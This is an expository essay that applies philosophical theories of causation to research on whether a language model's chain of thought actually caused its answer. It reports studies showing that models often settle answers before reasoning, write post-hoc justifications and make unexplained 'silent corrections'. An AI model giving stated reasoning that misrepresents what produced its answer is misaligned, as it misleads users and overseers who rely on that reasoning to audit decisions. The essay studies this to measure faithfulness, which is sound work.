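# Theories of causation and the claim that a model's stated reasoning caused its answer

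## What it means to say that stated reasoning caused an answer

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. For example, a model adding two numbers may write out the partial sums before giving the total. Users first asked for such text because it made answers more accurate, and developers now train "reasoning models" to produce it by default. Many readers also treat the chain as an account of how the model reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues estimated in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treat the chain as a way to interpret the model. The share was 38% among the medical papers.

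Reading a chain this way usually assumes that the model gave its answer because of the reasoning it wrote. Researchers have built many tests of this causal claim, and the tests can give conflicting results for the same run of a model, partly because they are based on different ideas of what a cause is.

### How a model writes a chain

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the model runs again with that token added. The model produces its reasoning, and then its answer, by this same process. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a request for reasoning makes the response open with a phrase about going step by step, and next-word prediction then supplies the steps.

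Attention is the part of the network that carries information from one position in the text to another. At each token, it can draw on every earlier position but no later one. The answer comes after both the question and the chain, so it can draw on both. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts its analysis from this point. The design doesn't force the answer to come from the chain. The model has processed the whole question before it writes the chain's first word, and on an easy question that may be enough to produce the answer.

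In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether a model's eventual answer can be predicted before it writes its chain of thought. They gave five small models four kinds of two-way question, recorded the models' activations at the last token before the chain, and built a linear classifier (a "probe") to predict the answer from them. They scored the probe by AUC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On three of the four tasks, the probe scored above 0.9 for nearly every model. On logical deduction, where writing a chain generally helped accuracy most, it scored only 0.69 to 0.88. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction flipped many answers, in most cases far more than an equal push in an unrelated direction did.

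The probe result is more solid than the push result. Cox and colleagues applied the push at every later position, including the answer itself, so the flips may not come from changing a decision made before the chain. In the one reasoning model they tried, the probe had some success and the push had very little. Still, a simple classifier can read off the answer before the reasoning starts, which is good evidence that the order of the text is a poor guide to what produced the answer.

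### Faithfulness

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the extent that it reflects the process that produced the answer. They usually take this definition from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which covers explanations of language software in general. The paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Suppose a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the system's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may then be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

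Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledged that the definition of faithfulness doesn't specify what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two such processes. They found no standard answer, only tests devised separately for each paper. They also thought that strict faithfulness would probably never be found, and asked the field to measure degrees of faithfulness.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) still uses this definition. Because it holds that the internal computation is not directly observable, it measures behaviour, testing whether seeing the chain helps a predictor guess the model's answer to a similar question. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a faithful chain must be sound as reasoning, causally relevant to the answer, and complete about what mattered. The soundness requirement seems misplaced, because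 a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, and Jacovi and Goldberg had insisted that explanations of wrong predictions be treated the same as explanations of right ones. Zaman and Srivastava dispute the need for completeness in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that any short text must leave things out and that an omission need not make it unfaithful.

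Faithfulness and causation overlap but are not the same. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) describe a person who remembers the answer to 4 + 7 and writes out the working only because someone asked for it. The working justifies the answer but played no part in producing it. A chain of thought could also accurately describe a computation that had already finished, in which case it would be faithful but would not have caused the answer.

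### Four claims in one sentence

"The reasoning caused the answer" can express at least four different claims, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

Saying that stated reasoning caused an answer can mean that the model would have answered differently without a chain of reasoning. Researchers test this by comparing answers with and without a chain. Cox and colleagues found that a chain raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, from 65.4% to 89.6% on logical deduction, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on spotting anachronisms. Such a gain could come from the extra computation that longer output gives a model, whatever the words are, rather than from the content of the chain. Bao and colleagues cite an experiment in which models solved algorithmic tasks with filler tokens in place of reasoning.

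It can also mean that this chain mattered, so that a different text in the same place would have led to a different answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes between cutting the chain short, which tests whether the model needs it, and planting an error, which tests whether the chain constrains what comes next. In Cox and colleagues' experiments on the anachronism questions, the models mostly did not need a chain but often followed a bad one. Replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed at most a fifth of the answers, while inserting a chain with a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer changed more than half in every model.

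A narrower claim is that a particular step mattered. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) distinguishes claims about the whole chain from claims about single steps, and a chain can easily contain one step that has an effect among several that have none. Kang and colleagues tested single steps in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, by changing one number in a written addition and checking the number the model wrote next. If the researchers change "511 + 30" to "611 + 30", a model that relies on the step should write 641. Averaged over five kinds of step, the model followed the change 39.3% of the time. That figure measures a step's effect on the next piece of text, and the effect might not last until the answer.

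The most demanding claim is that the reasons stated in the chain are the ones that produced the answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) calls this introspective faithfulness and separates it from the question of whether the chain has any causal effect. Barez and colleagues describe a chain in which the model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when the correct value is 13, and a few lines later uses 13 to calculate the perimeter without mentioning the change. The chain as a whole may well have helped, but following the written steps would give a different perimeter, so some other computation must have supplied the 13.

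### General claims and claims about one run

Causal claims also differ in how much they cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) contrasts "The drought caused the famine" with "Drowsy driving causes crashes". One is about a particular drought and a particular famine. The other is about drowsy driving in general, and it can be true even though many drowsy drivers get home safely. (Philosophers call these "token" and "type" causation; "single-case" and "general" avoid a clash with the tokens of a language model.)

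A causal claim about a model's reasoning can be general, such as "chains of thought help this model with logic problems", or about a single case, such as "this chain led the model to reject this loan application". Applicants and auditors often care about the single case. Most tests measure rates over many runs, which support general claims. Applying a rate to a single case takes further argument, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. For instance, if chains correct some answers and spoil as many others, overall accuracy stays the same.

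Rates can also mislead because they count only the model's top choice, which reduces a mixed result to a yes or a no. Kang and colleagues examined the underlying probabilities and found that the original number and the altered number often both had substantial probability in the same run. They concluded that a step is usually part working computation and part justification, in varying proportions.

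Language models are easier to study than droughts in one respect, because a researcher who has the model's weights can replay a run with a single thing changed. The conclusion a replay supports depends on what the researcher changes and what stays fixed, and a notation helps to specify both.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables and equations. ("Model" here means a scientific model, not a language model.) Some variables get their values from outside the system, and the equations determine each of the rest from the values of other variables. A graph can summarise the equations, with an arrow from X to Y wherever X appears in the equation for Y.

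The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates interventions with a gas grill. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), and the meat cooks according to the flame. With the gas on high and the igniter pressed, the meat comes out well done. If someone instead sets the flame to low (1) by other means, regardless of the knob's position, the meat comes out rare and the gas level stays high. This intervention replaces the equation for the flame with "Flame = 1" and leaves every other equation intact. It is written do(Flame = 1), or in general do(X = x).

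Setting a variable, which is called an intervention, differs from observing it. A cook who sees a low flame can infer that the gas is probably low, but a cook who turned the flame down learns nothing about the gas from seeing it low. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention need not be a human act, and any suitably independent outside process counts.

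For a chain of thought, let Q be the question, C the chain and A the answer:

- C := f(Q, U₁)
- A := g(Q, C, U₂)

The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side determines the left, not the reverse. U₁ and U₂ stand for all other influences, chiefly the random draws used to pick tokens. The graph has a path from question to chain to answer, and a direct arrow from question to answer. To carry out do(C = c), a researcher pastes the text c where the chain would be and lets the model answer. This removes the equation for C and should leave the equation for A unchanged, but whether it does is an empirical question.

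*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses this graph to define faithful reasoning as reasoning in which the question influences the answer through the chain, and it treats the direct arrow as a shortcut. Bao and colleagues tested which arrows operate in practice by corrupting the chain while holding the question fixed, then rewording or biasing the instructions while holding the chain fixed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, corrupted chains cut accuracy on school word problems from 74.2% to 1.8%, and changes to the instructions had almost no effect. On long addition problems, corrupted chains made no significant difference, while a biased instruction cut accuracy from 78.2% to 22.8%. So the same model seems to fit a different graph for each task. These figures are averages, however, and corrupting the chains may still have had a small effect on the addition problems.

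A direct arrow from the question to the answer is not always a fault. If the prompt asks only for the sum, it should affect the answer directly. Whether an arrow is direct also depends on the choice of variables. If we add a variable for a sum that the model computes internally, the single arrow becomes a path through that variable.

### The example of 204 + 443

One of the additions that Kang and colleagues used was 204 + 443. In the chain the model adds 400, then 40, then 3, gets 647, and mentions that total twice more before answering. A simplified version of the case, with equations that are not theirs, has four variables besides the question Q:

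- M := the sum of the numbers in Q, computed internally
- C := the sum of the numbers in Q, worked out in the chain
- T := 1 if the chain passes a check made from Q and C, and 0 if it fails
- A := C if T = 1, and M if T = 0

A chain with the right sum passes the check, and one with a wrong sum, such as 648, fails it. In the actual run, M = 647, C = 647, T = 1 and A = 647.

The check idealises a result from Kang and colleagues. When they altered only the last mention of the total in the chain, the model always gave the original answer. When they altered the last two mentions to match each other, it gave the altered answer 99.2% of the time. The model seems to use the chain's contents when the chain is consistent and to draw on another source when it is not. In the real process, both sources are often active at once, to varying degrees, whereas T is either on or off.

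Once every equation and value is given, people can disagree only about what makes something a cause. On the counterfactual view, in its simplest form, the stated reasoning caused the answer if the answer would not have occurred without it. On the interventionist view, the reasoning is a cause of the answer if some intervention on the reasoning would change the answer, perhaps with other variables held at chosen values. On the mechanistic view, the reasoning caused the answer if a connected series of operations inside the model led from one to the other. Researchers look for such a series with methods such as activation patching, which replaces internal values with values from another run. On the actual-causation view, this particular reasoning caused this particular answer if the answer depends on the reasoning when certain other facts of the run are held as they were. This condition is meant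 to handle preemption and overdetermination, in which a backup or a second sufficient cause hides the dependence.

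## The counterfactual view

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. The simplest version of the counterfactual view is the but-for test: would the model have given this answer without the chain of thought? Researchers who delete a chain or cut it short are asking this question.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the view its best-known form in 1973 and revised it in 2000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) covers both versions and the objections that prompted the revision.

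### Lewis's theory

Lewis first had to explain when a counterfactual is true. He compared possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone, by how closely each resembles the actual world. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. Lewis believed these worlds exist, but most philosophers who use the method do not.

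He then defined causal dependence for separate events c and e that both happened. Event e depends on c if e would not have happened without c. The events must be separate because a whole can depend on its parts without being caused by them. For example, writing "Larry" depends on writing "rr" but is not caused by it.

Lewis also ruled out reasoning backwards from a change, because he held the past as it was until about the moment of the change. If we suppose that a model had written no chain, the question stays the same. We can't infer that the question must have been easier and that the answer would have been different for that reason. A replayed run of a language model keeps the past fixed in this way almost exactly.

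Models generate their words partly at random, so an answer might have been possible but much less likely without the chain. In 1986 Lewis extended his definition to such cases by saying that e also depends on c if the chance of e would have been much lower without c. If someone turns up a dial that makes a bomb more likely to explode, and the bomb explodes, turning the dial was a cause, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway.

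An event can also cause an effect that does not depend on it directly. Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator. One shoots and kills him, and the other holds fire on seeing her pull the trigger. Had she not taken aim, her partner would have shot him instead, so the death does not depend on her aim. Lewis therefore defined a cause as the start of a series of events that ends in the effect, where each event depends on the one before. (Lewis's term was "causal chain"; "series" avoids confusion with chains of thought.) The bullet's flight depends on her aim, and the death depends on the bullet's flight because her partner has already held back by then. No such series leads from the partner to the death.

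This solution fails when the backup process is still under way as the main cause produces the effect. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock is also in the air, so at every point in the flight of Suzy's rock, the bottle would have broken without it. Lewis replaced dependence with influence in his 2000 theory to handle such cases. One event influences another if a range of fairly small changes to the first would change whether, when or how the second happens, and one event causes another if a chain of such influences connects them. The bottle would have broken differently if Suzy's rock had been lighter, but a similar change to Billy's rock would have made no difference.

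Critics object that influence is too weak a condition for causation. If rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February, the rain influences the fire, but few people would say the rain caused it.

The main attraction of the counterfactual view is Lewis's thought that a cause is "something that makes a difference". Suppose a chain of thought gives a bad reason for rejecting a loan, but the model would have rejected the loan whatever it wrote. Correcting the reason would not have helped the applicant, and the but-for test does not count it as a cause. The view is also practical. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024), the main critic of how researchers apply the view to neural networks, still recommends it because counterfactuals are hard to obtain in medicine but easy to run on a network.

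### Removing the chain

Much of the later testing follows Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They collected chains of thought from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks, cut each chain off after each sentence in turn, and asked for an answer each time. The model's answer with the full chain differed from its answer with no chain more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

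These rates were largely unrelated to how much the chains improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, chains raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet cutting them short changed more answers than on any task except algebra. Accuracy can stay about the same even when many answers change, so a but-for test has to compare the answers themselves.

A counterfactual claim also has to specify what "without the chain" means. The model could write nothing, meaningless filler of the same length, or a different chain. Lanham and colleagues tried filler by replacing chains with rows of dots, and found no gain over writing nothing. They concluded that the extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of a chain.

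Newer models do not all behave this way. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites experiments in which 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on questions that require linking three facts. The choice of filler can also matter a great deal. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-235B got about 90% of four-digit multiplication problems right. Filler made of Fibonacci numbers improved its accuracy slightly, while lists of animals or fruits cut it to almost zero.

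Comparing a model's answers with and without its chain of reasoning measures the effect of the extra computation as well as the effect of the chain's content. Replacing the chain with filler keeps the extra computation but can disrupt the model, which makes the chain look more important than it was. Replacing it with a different chain tests whether this particular reasoning mattered, but not whether the model needed to reason at all.

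Lewis's idea of closest worlds helps to choose among these alternatives. If the claim is that this particular chain caused the answer, the closest world is probably one in which the random draws came out differently and the model wrote another chain. If the claim is that reasoning of any kind caused the answer, the comparison must be with a world in which the model wrote no chain at all.

### Answers that survive removal

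Cox and colleagues tested the effect of removing the chain of thought on the same five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models they used for their probes. The four tasks involved anachronisms, logic puzzles, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each of the 20 pairs of model and task, they took 50 correct responses, replaced the chain with an ellipsis and asked the model for the answer.

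In 18 of the 20 pairs, at most 20% of the answers changed, and in five pairs none did. Both exceptions were on the sports questions, where 52% of answers changed for the larger Gemma model and 32% for the smallest Qwen model. By the but-for test, most of these chains did not cause the answers that followed them.

The logic puzzle results are a reason not to read too much into this. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 83.2% with a chain, yet the ellipsis changed none of its 50 answers. One likely reason is that in the accuracy test, Cox and colleagues also removed the reasoning from the four worked examples in the prompt. They left it in for the ellipsis test, and they think this probably made the questions easier.

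The probes described earlier could usually predict the answer before the chain began, which suggests why so many answers survived. Cox and colleagues also found that the advantage of pushing activations along the probe's direction over pushing them in an unrelated direction was greatest in the larger models.

They then had another model, GPT-5-mini, classify the chains that went with flipped answers. Some contained a false premise that supported the new answer. For instance, one model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, and accepted a sentence it had previously called implausible. Others had true premises but a conclusion that did not follow. In one of these, the model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were.

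Cox and colleagues take the unsupported conclusions as evidence that the push could change the answer without going through the chain. That evidence is fairly thin, because in a sample of 200 classifications only 40 chains had true premises and an unsupported conclusion, while 108 had both a false premise and an unsupported conclusion. Where the push produced a false premise, that premise may have helped produce the answer, and the chain would then be a causal step between the push and the answer.

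The results also may not extend to models trained to reason. On GPT-OSS-20B, the push had very little effect, and the probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models mostly settle the answer while writing the chain.

### When the answer settles

Reasoning models write much longer chains, and researchers have looked for the point at which the answer settles by stopping the model after each step and making it answer at once. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* with five reasoning models on five sets of mathematics and science problems. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the earliest step at which the forced answer matched the eventual one.

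A first match doesn't establish that a model has settled on its answer, although Min and colleagues describe the models as committed by then. The match can be a lucky guess, and a model can leave an answer and come back to it. Even an answer that seems settled can change. When Min and colleagues stopped the model after three identical forced answers in a row, the answer was wrong 64% of the time. In about 55% of those failures, the full chain reached the right answer.

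Counting from the last change of answer avoids this problem. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. The 4-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change. Once the researchers had smoothed out brief flips, the forced answer never changed on about half the multiple-choice questions, so the whole chain fails the but-for test for those questions.

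Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied runs in which the chain did matter. They discarded runs that were already correct without a chain and runs in which the chain raised the model's confidence by less than 0.5. In the rest, confidence tended to jump at a single sentence. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the chain for Google's Gemma 4, and after 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B. They call everything after the jump "epiphenomenal", meaning it has no effect on the answer.

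Deleting the text after the jump left the answer unchanged, but corrupting it sometimes changed the answer. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in that text while GPT-OSS-20B worked on competition mathematics. The answer changed in 5% of runs when they altered a fifth of the numbers, and in 28% when they altered half. On the 1973 theory, deletion shows that the answer did not depend on the later text. On the 2000 theory, the later text may still have influenced the answer, although altering half the numbers is not a small change. The later text seems better described as "redundant" than as "epiphenomenal".

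Two further papers distinguish when an answer forms from what causes it. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses "temporal faithfulness" to mean whether a model stops writing once its answer is recoverable, and treats causal faithfulness separately. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a study of nine open models, concludes that a reasoning chain can improve accuracy without revealing when the answer formed.

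### Resampling a sentence

Forced answering tends to undervalue early sentences. A plan near the start of a chain may lead the model to do a calculation much later that settles the answer. If a researcher stops the model straight after the plan, the calculation never happens and the plan appears to have had no effect.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model carry on instead. They went back to the start of a sentence, had the model write a new one in its place, and let it finish the chain and answer. They did this 100 times for each sentence, and compared the answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the original. Some replacements merely reworded the original, so they counted only those with a sufficiently different meaning. The importance of a sentence S is then

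- importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of answers with S in place, A′ is the answer after T replaces S, and T ≉ S means that T differs in meaning from S. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same.

This is close to the probabilistic version of Lewis's question, since it concerns how the chances of each answer would have differed without the sentence. The filter on meaning also determines what counts as "without", because it treats a replacement sentence as a different event only when the meaning changes, not just the wording.

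Bogdan and colleagues applied the measure to a small sample of 20 chains from one 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, covering ten difficult mathematics problems. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step ranked highest. When forced answering was used on the same chains, calculations ranked highest. Both results can be right, because a calculation may change the answer the model would give at that point even if it follows almost automatically from an earlier plan.

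Resampling can also miss a cause when the model has a backup. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that reasoning models often bring a deleted idea back later in the chain, which can make the original sentence look unimportant. (How resampling compares with editing the text by hand is a question for a later section.)

### Necessity and sufficiency

Lewis's test concerns whether a cause was necessary. In statistics, Tian and Pearl defined probabilities for necessity, for sufficiency, and for both together. As *From Plausible to Causal* (2026) explains, the probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would have been absent without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred.

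Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapted these to chains of thought. Let q be the question, y the correct answer, S a chain, and S̄ the missing or faulty chain that the model actually used in a failed run. Let S′ be the chain S with one step replaced by a faulty one and all later steps written afresh. Then:

- Sufficiency of the chain: PS = P(A_do(S) = y | A ≠ y, S̄, q)
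- Necessity of the step: PN = P(A_do(S′) ≠ y | A = y, S, q)
- Both together: PNS = P(A_do(S) = y and A_do(S′) ≠ y)

A_do(S) is the answer the model would give if a researcher set the chain to S. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that the model would be right with a step and wrong without it. PNS is hard to measure because it concerns two versions of the same run, and only one of them can happen. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with the step and 60% of the time without it. If the two versions use separate random draws, PNS is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If they use the same draws and the step never turns a right answer into a wrong one, PNS is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) uses fresh draws for the version that did not happen, which matches how researchers rerun language models.

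Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the full chain always gives the right answer. PNS is then the chance of a wrong answer after replacing the step, or 1 − P(A = y | do(S′), q). They estimate it by rerunning the chain several times from the replacement, and drop any step whose estimated PNS is below a threshold.

On school word problems, this method cut the chains of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. So most steps in these easy chains seem to have been unnecessary. On hard competition problems, the average fell only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. Another model judges whether each rerun is coherent and logical as well as whether its answer is right, so the scores are not purely causal. The method also requires the correct answer in advance, which makes the gain in accuracy hard to interpret.

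### The but-for test on 204 + 443

In the running example, the model answers with its written sum (C) if the chain passes a check (T = 1), and with its internal sum (M) if not (T = 0). In the actual run, the chain passed and both sums were 647.

If the chain is removed, it cannot pass the check, so T = 0 and the model answers with M, which is 647. The model also answers 647 if the chain is replaced with filler, with a chain that fails the check because its total is wrong, or with another chain that has the right total. The answer is the same on every reading of "without the chain", so the chain was not a cause under the but-for test.

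That verdict is hard to accept, because the model took its answer from the chain and the internal sum was only a backup. The but-for test gives the same result for both, because the answer is still 647 when either one alone is removed.

### Redundant causes

Mueller argues that this kind of error is systematic in research on neural networks. Suppose two neurons each push a third close to its maximum. Switching off either one barely changes the third, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Large networks are highly redundant, and engineers can often remove many of their connections without much loss of performance.

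Researchers have also found that some networks have "backup heads", parts of the attention mechanism that become active only after someone disables the parts that normally do the job. This is preemption, as with the assassins. In overdetermination, both causes operate and each alone would have been enough. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects often add up, so each can be detected on its own.

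Mueller's remedy is to vary the tests. Researchers can disable components in groups, and can also switch on a component that was inactive to see whether it produces the behaviour. The equivalent for a chain of thought would be to remove the chain and the internal sum together. In the running example, this would leave the model with no source for 647, but it would not show which source the model had used. (The actual-causation view deals with redundant causes formally.)

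### Whether a series of dependences helps

Lewis had an answer to preemption in the series of dependences, and whether it works for the running example depends on details that the equations leave out. Suppose the check comes first and shuts off one of the routes:

- R := C if T = 1, and otherwise nothing
- N := M if T = 0, and otherwise nothing
- A := whichever of R and N has a value

R is the value carried from the chain to the answer, and N is the value carried from the internal sum. In the actual run, R = 647 and N is empty. R depends on the chain, since without a chain it would be empty. The answer depends on R, because by that stage the other route has shut and nothing else could supply 647. A series of dependences therefore runs from the chain through R to the answer, so the chain was a cause. No such series runs from the internal sum to the answer, because N is empty whatever M is.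 This verdict seems right, and it matches the one in the case of the assassins.

But suppose the internal sum always reaches the answer stage and the model gives priority to the chain. Then N always equals M, and A equals R if R has a value and N otherwise. The model gives the same answers as before, but removing R now leaves the answer at 647, so the answer does not depend on R and the series breaks. Philosophers compare such cases to soldiers who hear a major and a sergeant shout the same order and obey the major because of rank.

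The influence account handles this case better. If R had been 648 instead of 647, with the check unchanged, the model would have answered 648. The chain influences R and R influences the answer, so the chain counts as a cause again. But the account faces the same objection that critics raised about the December rain. Almost any change to a model's text shifts its probabilities slightly, so nearly every sentence will have some influence on what follows. Lewis required a "substantial" range of changes that are "not too distant", but he did not say how to measure either.

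Both versions of the theory also assume that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Mueller shows that dependence does not follow this rule. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Lewis accepted that the boulder caused the survival. He thought this sounds wrong because boulders generally kill hikers, and people confuse that general fact with what happened on this occasion.

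Chains of thought can have the same structure. A model makes a mistake, detects it, starts again more carefully and gets the right answer, which it would also have got without the mistake. On Lewis's theory, the mistake is a cause of the right answer. That may be acceptable as an account of how the run unfolded, but it would be odd to tell a user that the model was right because of its mistake.

Mueller cites conditions under which dependence carries over from the first event to the outcome. It does so if the first event can bring about every possible state of the middle event and every path to the outcome goes through the middle event. A chain of thought generally fails the second condition because the answer can depend directly on the question. Showing that the question shaped the chain and that the chain shaped the answer therefore does not establish that the question affected the answer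 through the chain.

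## The interventionist view

The but-for test removes a possible cause and lets everything else respond, so a backup cause can hide the first cause's effect. Interventionists also allow the researcher to hold the backup fixed. On their view, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, possibly while other variables are held at chosen values.

The philosopher James Woodward set out this account in *Making Things Happen* (2003) and wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject. Its basic idea is that people can use causes to control their effects. Much of the formal apparatus, including the notation do(X = x), comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Woodward worried that Pearl's definition of an intervention was circular. Pearl's interventions on X leave intact any equation linking X to Y, so the definition of a change to X seems to include the effect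 of X on Y. Woodward's definition uses four conditions that a researcher can check without knowing whether X affects Y.

### What counts as an intervention

Suppose a researcher replaces a model's chain of thought to see whether the answer changes. The replacement is an intervention on the chain, with respect to the answer, if:

- the replacement alone determines what the chain is, and the model's usual process for writing it has no effect;
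- the replacement affects the answer only through the chain;
- nothing that led to the replacement also affects the answer by a route that bypasses the chain;
- every other cause of the answer stays as it was, except those that lie between the chain and the answer.

Medical trials can violate the condition that an intervention affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Patients may recover because they expect to, which makes a useless drug appear to work. Similarly, editing a chain of thought might change the answer because the model detects the edit, not because of the content of the new text (a later section covers this problem).

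The condition about shared causes rules out a different mistake, which is choosing an intervention based on something that also affects the outcome. If an experimenter sets a barometer's needle according to the air pressure, the needle will still predict storms, although it causes none. Similarly, if a researcher planted errors only in the reasoning chains for hard problems, the errors would be associated with wrong answers partly because the problems were hard.

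These conditions use causal terms, so Woodward does not claim to explain causation in terms of anything more basic. As is normal in an experiment, the researcher has to know some causal facts already, such as how the edit came about, but does not need to know the one under investigation.

Interventionists also read counterfactuals more strictly than Lewis did. Lewis would judge the statement "If the model had written a different chain, it would have answered differently" by only the closest worlds with a different chain, whereas interventionists count it as true only if every different chain would change the answer, which is hardly ever the case. The claim that the chain caused the answer is much weaker, since it requires only that at least one change to the chain would change the answer. To be informative, a causal claim therefore has to specify which change.

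### Total, direct and contributing causes

Woodward distinguishes three kinds of cause:

- X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y when everything downstream is free to respond.
- X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while further interventions hold all the other variables fixed.
- X is a contributing cause of Y along a particular route if changing X can change Y by that route, with variables off the route held fixed.

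A direct cause need not be a total cause. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, discusses a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes clots more likely. If the two effects cancelled out, taking the pill would leave a woman's overall risk unchanged, so the pill would not be a total cause of clots. It would still be a direct cause, because taking it would raise the risk if pregnancy status were held fixed.

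In a linear model with Z = bX and Y = aX + cZ, the total effect of X on Y is a + bc. This is zero when a = −bc, even though X affects Y both directly and through Z. Similarly, a hint in a question might push a model towards an answer while also prompting a chain of thought with reasoning against that answer. If the two effects cancelled, comparing answers with and without the hint would show no effect.

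### The case for the view

The best argument for interventionism is that researchers can use it to design experiments. Suppose one group of genes produces a trait, and a second group takes over if the first fails. Disabling only the first group leaves the trait unchanged. But a geneticist can disable the second group, then vary the first and see the trait change. This experiment follows the interventionist definition of a direct cause almost step by step.

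The view also allows for degrees. In background conditions B, the effect of changing X from x′ to x is

- E[Y | do(X = x), B] − E[Y | do(X = x′), B]

where E is the average value of Y. The background is part of the definition, so two teams that find different effects on different tasks need not disagree.

Omissions can be causes too. A gardener's failure to water a plant causes its death, because watering it would have kept it alive. Likewise, if a model skips a check that would have caught an error, the missing check is a cause of the wrong answer.

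### Inserting contrary reasoning

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models by starting each model's reasoning with a flawed argument and letting the model write the rest. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems, and GPT-5 screened the arguments. The problems cover seven tasks, including writing code, mathematics, legal decisions and judging whether a scientific paper should be accepted.

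They counted only problems on which the inserted argument opposed the conclusion that the model had reached by itself. Otherwise, an unchanged answer would mean nothing. If o is the original output and o′ is the output after the insertion, the model is faithful on a problem when

- χ(o) = 1, χ(o′) = 1 and κ(o, o′) = 1

Here χ stands for consistency. It is 1 if the reasoning, any explanation and the answer all support the same conclusion, or if the model openly justifies each change of position. κ stands for causal influence. It is 1 if the insertion changed the conclusion of either the model's own later reasoning or its answer.

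The models failed this test on 49.7% of problems. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B did best, passing on 73.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B passed on 27.5%. Average pass rates were lowest for code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%), and highest for legal decisions (70.2%).

Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion, not from a lack of influence. The GPT-OSS models often abandoned the inserted argument without explanation as soon as they started writing. The Qwen models more often departed from their own new reasoning in their explanation or answer. Han and colleagues call such unexplained repairs "silent corrections".

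The headline figure therefore mostly measures coherence, and an incoherent model may still have been strongly influenced by the text. Even κ is a loose guide to what caused the answer, because it is 1 when the insertion changes the later reasoning but not the answer, which was relatively common in the GPT-OSS models. The definition also penalises a model that points out the planted flaw and returns to its original conclusion, as a careful reasoner would. Such a model has no causal influence by this measure, so it counts as unfaithful.

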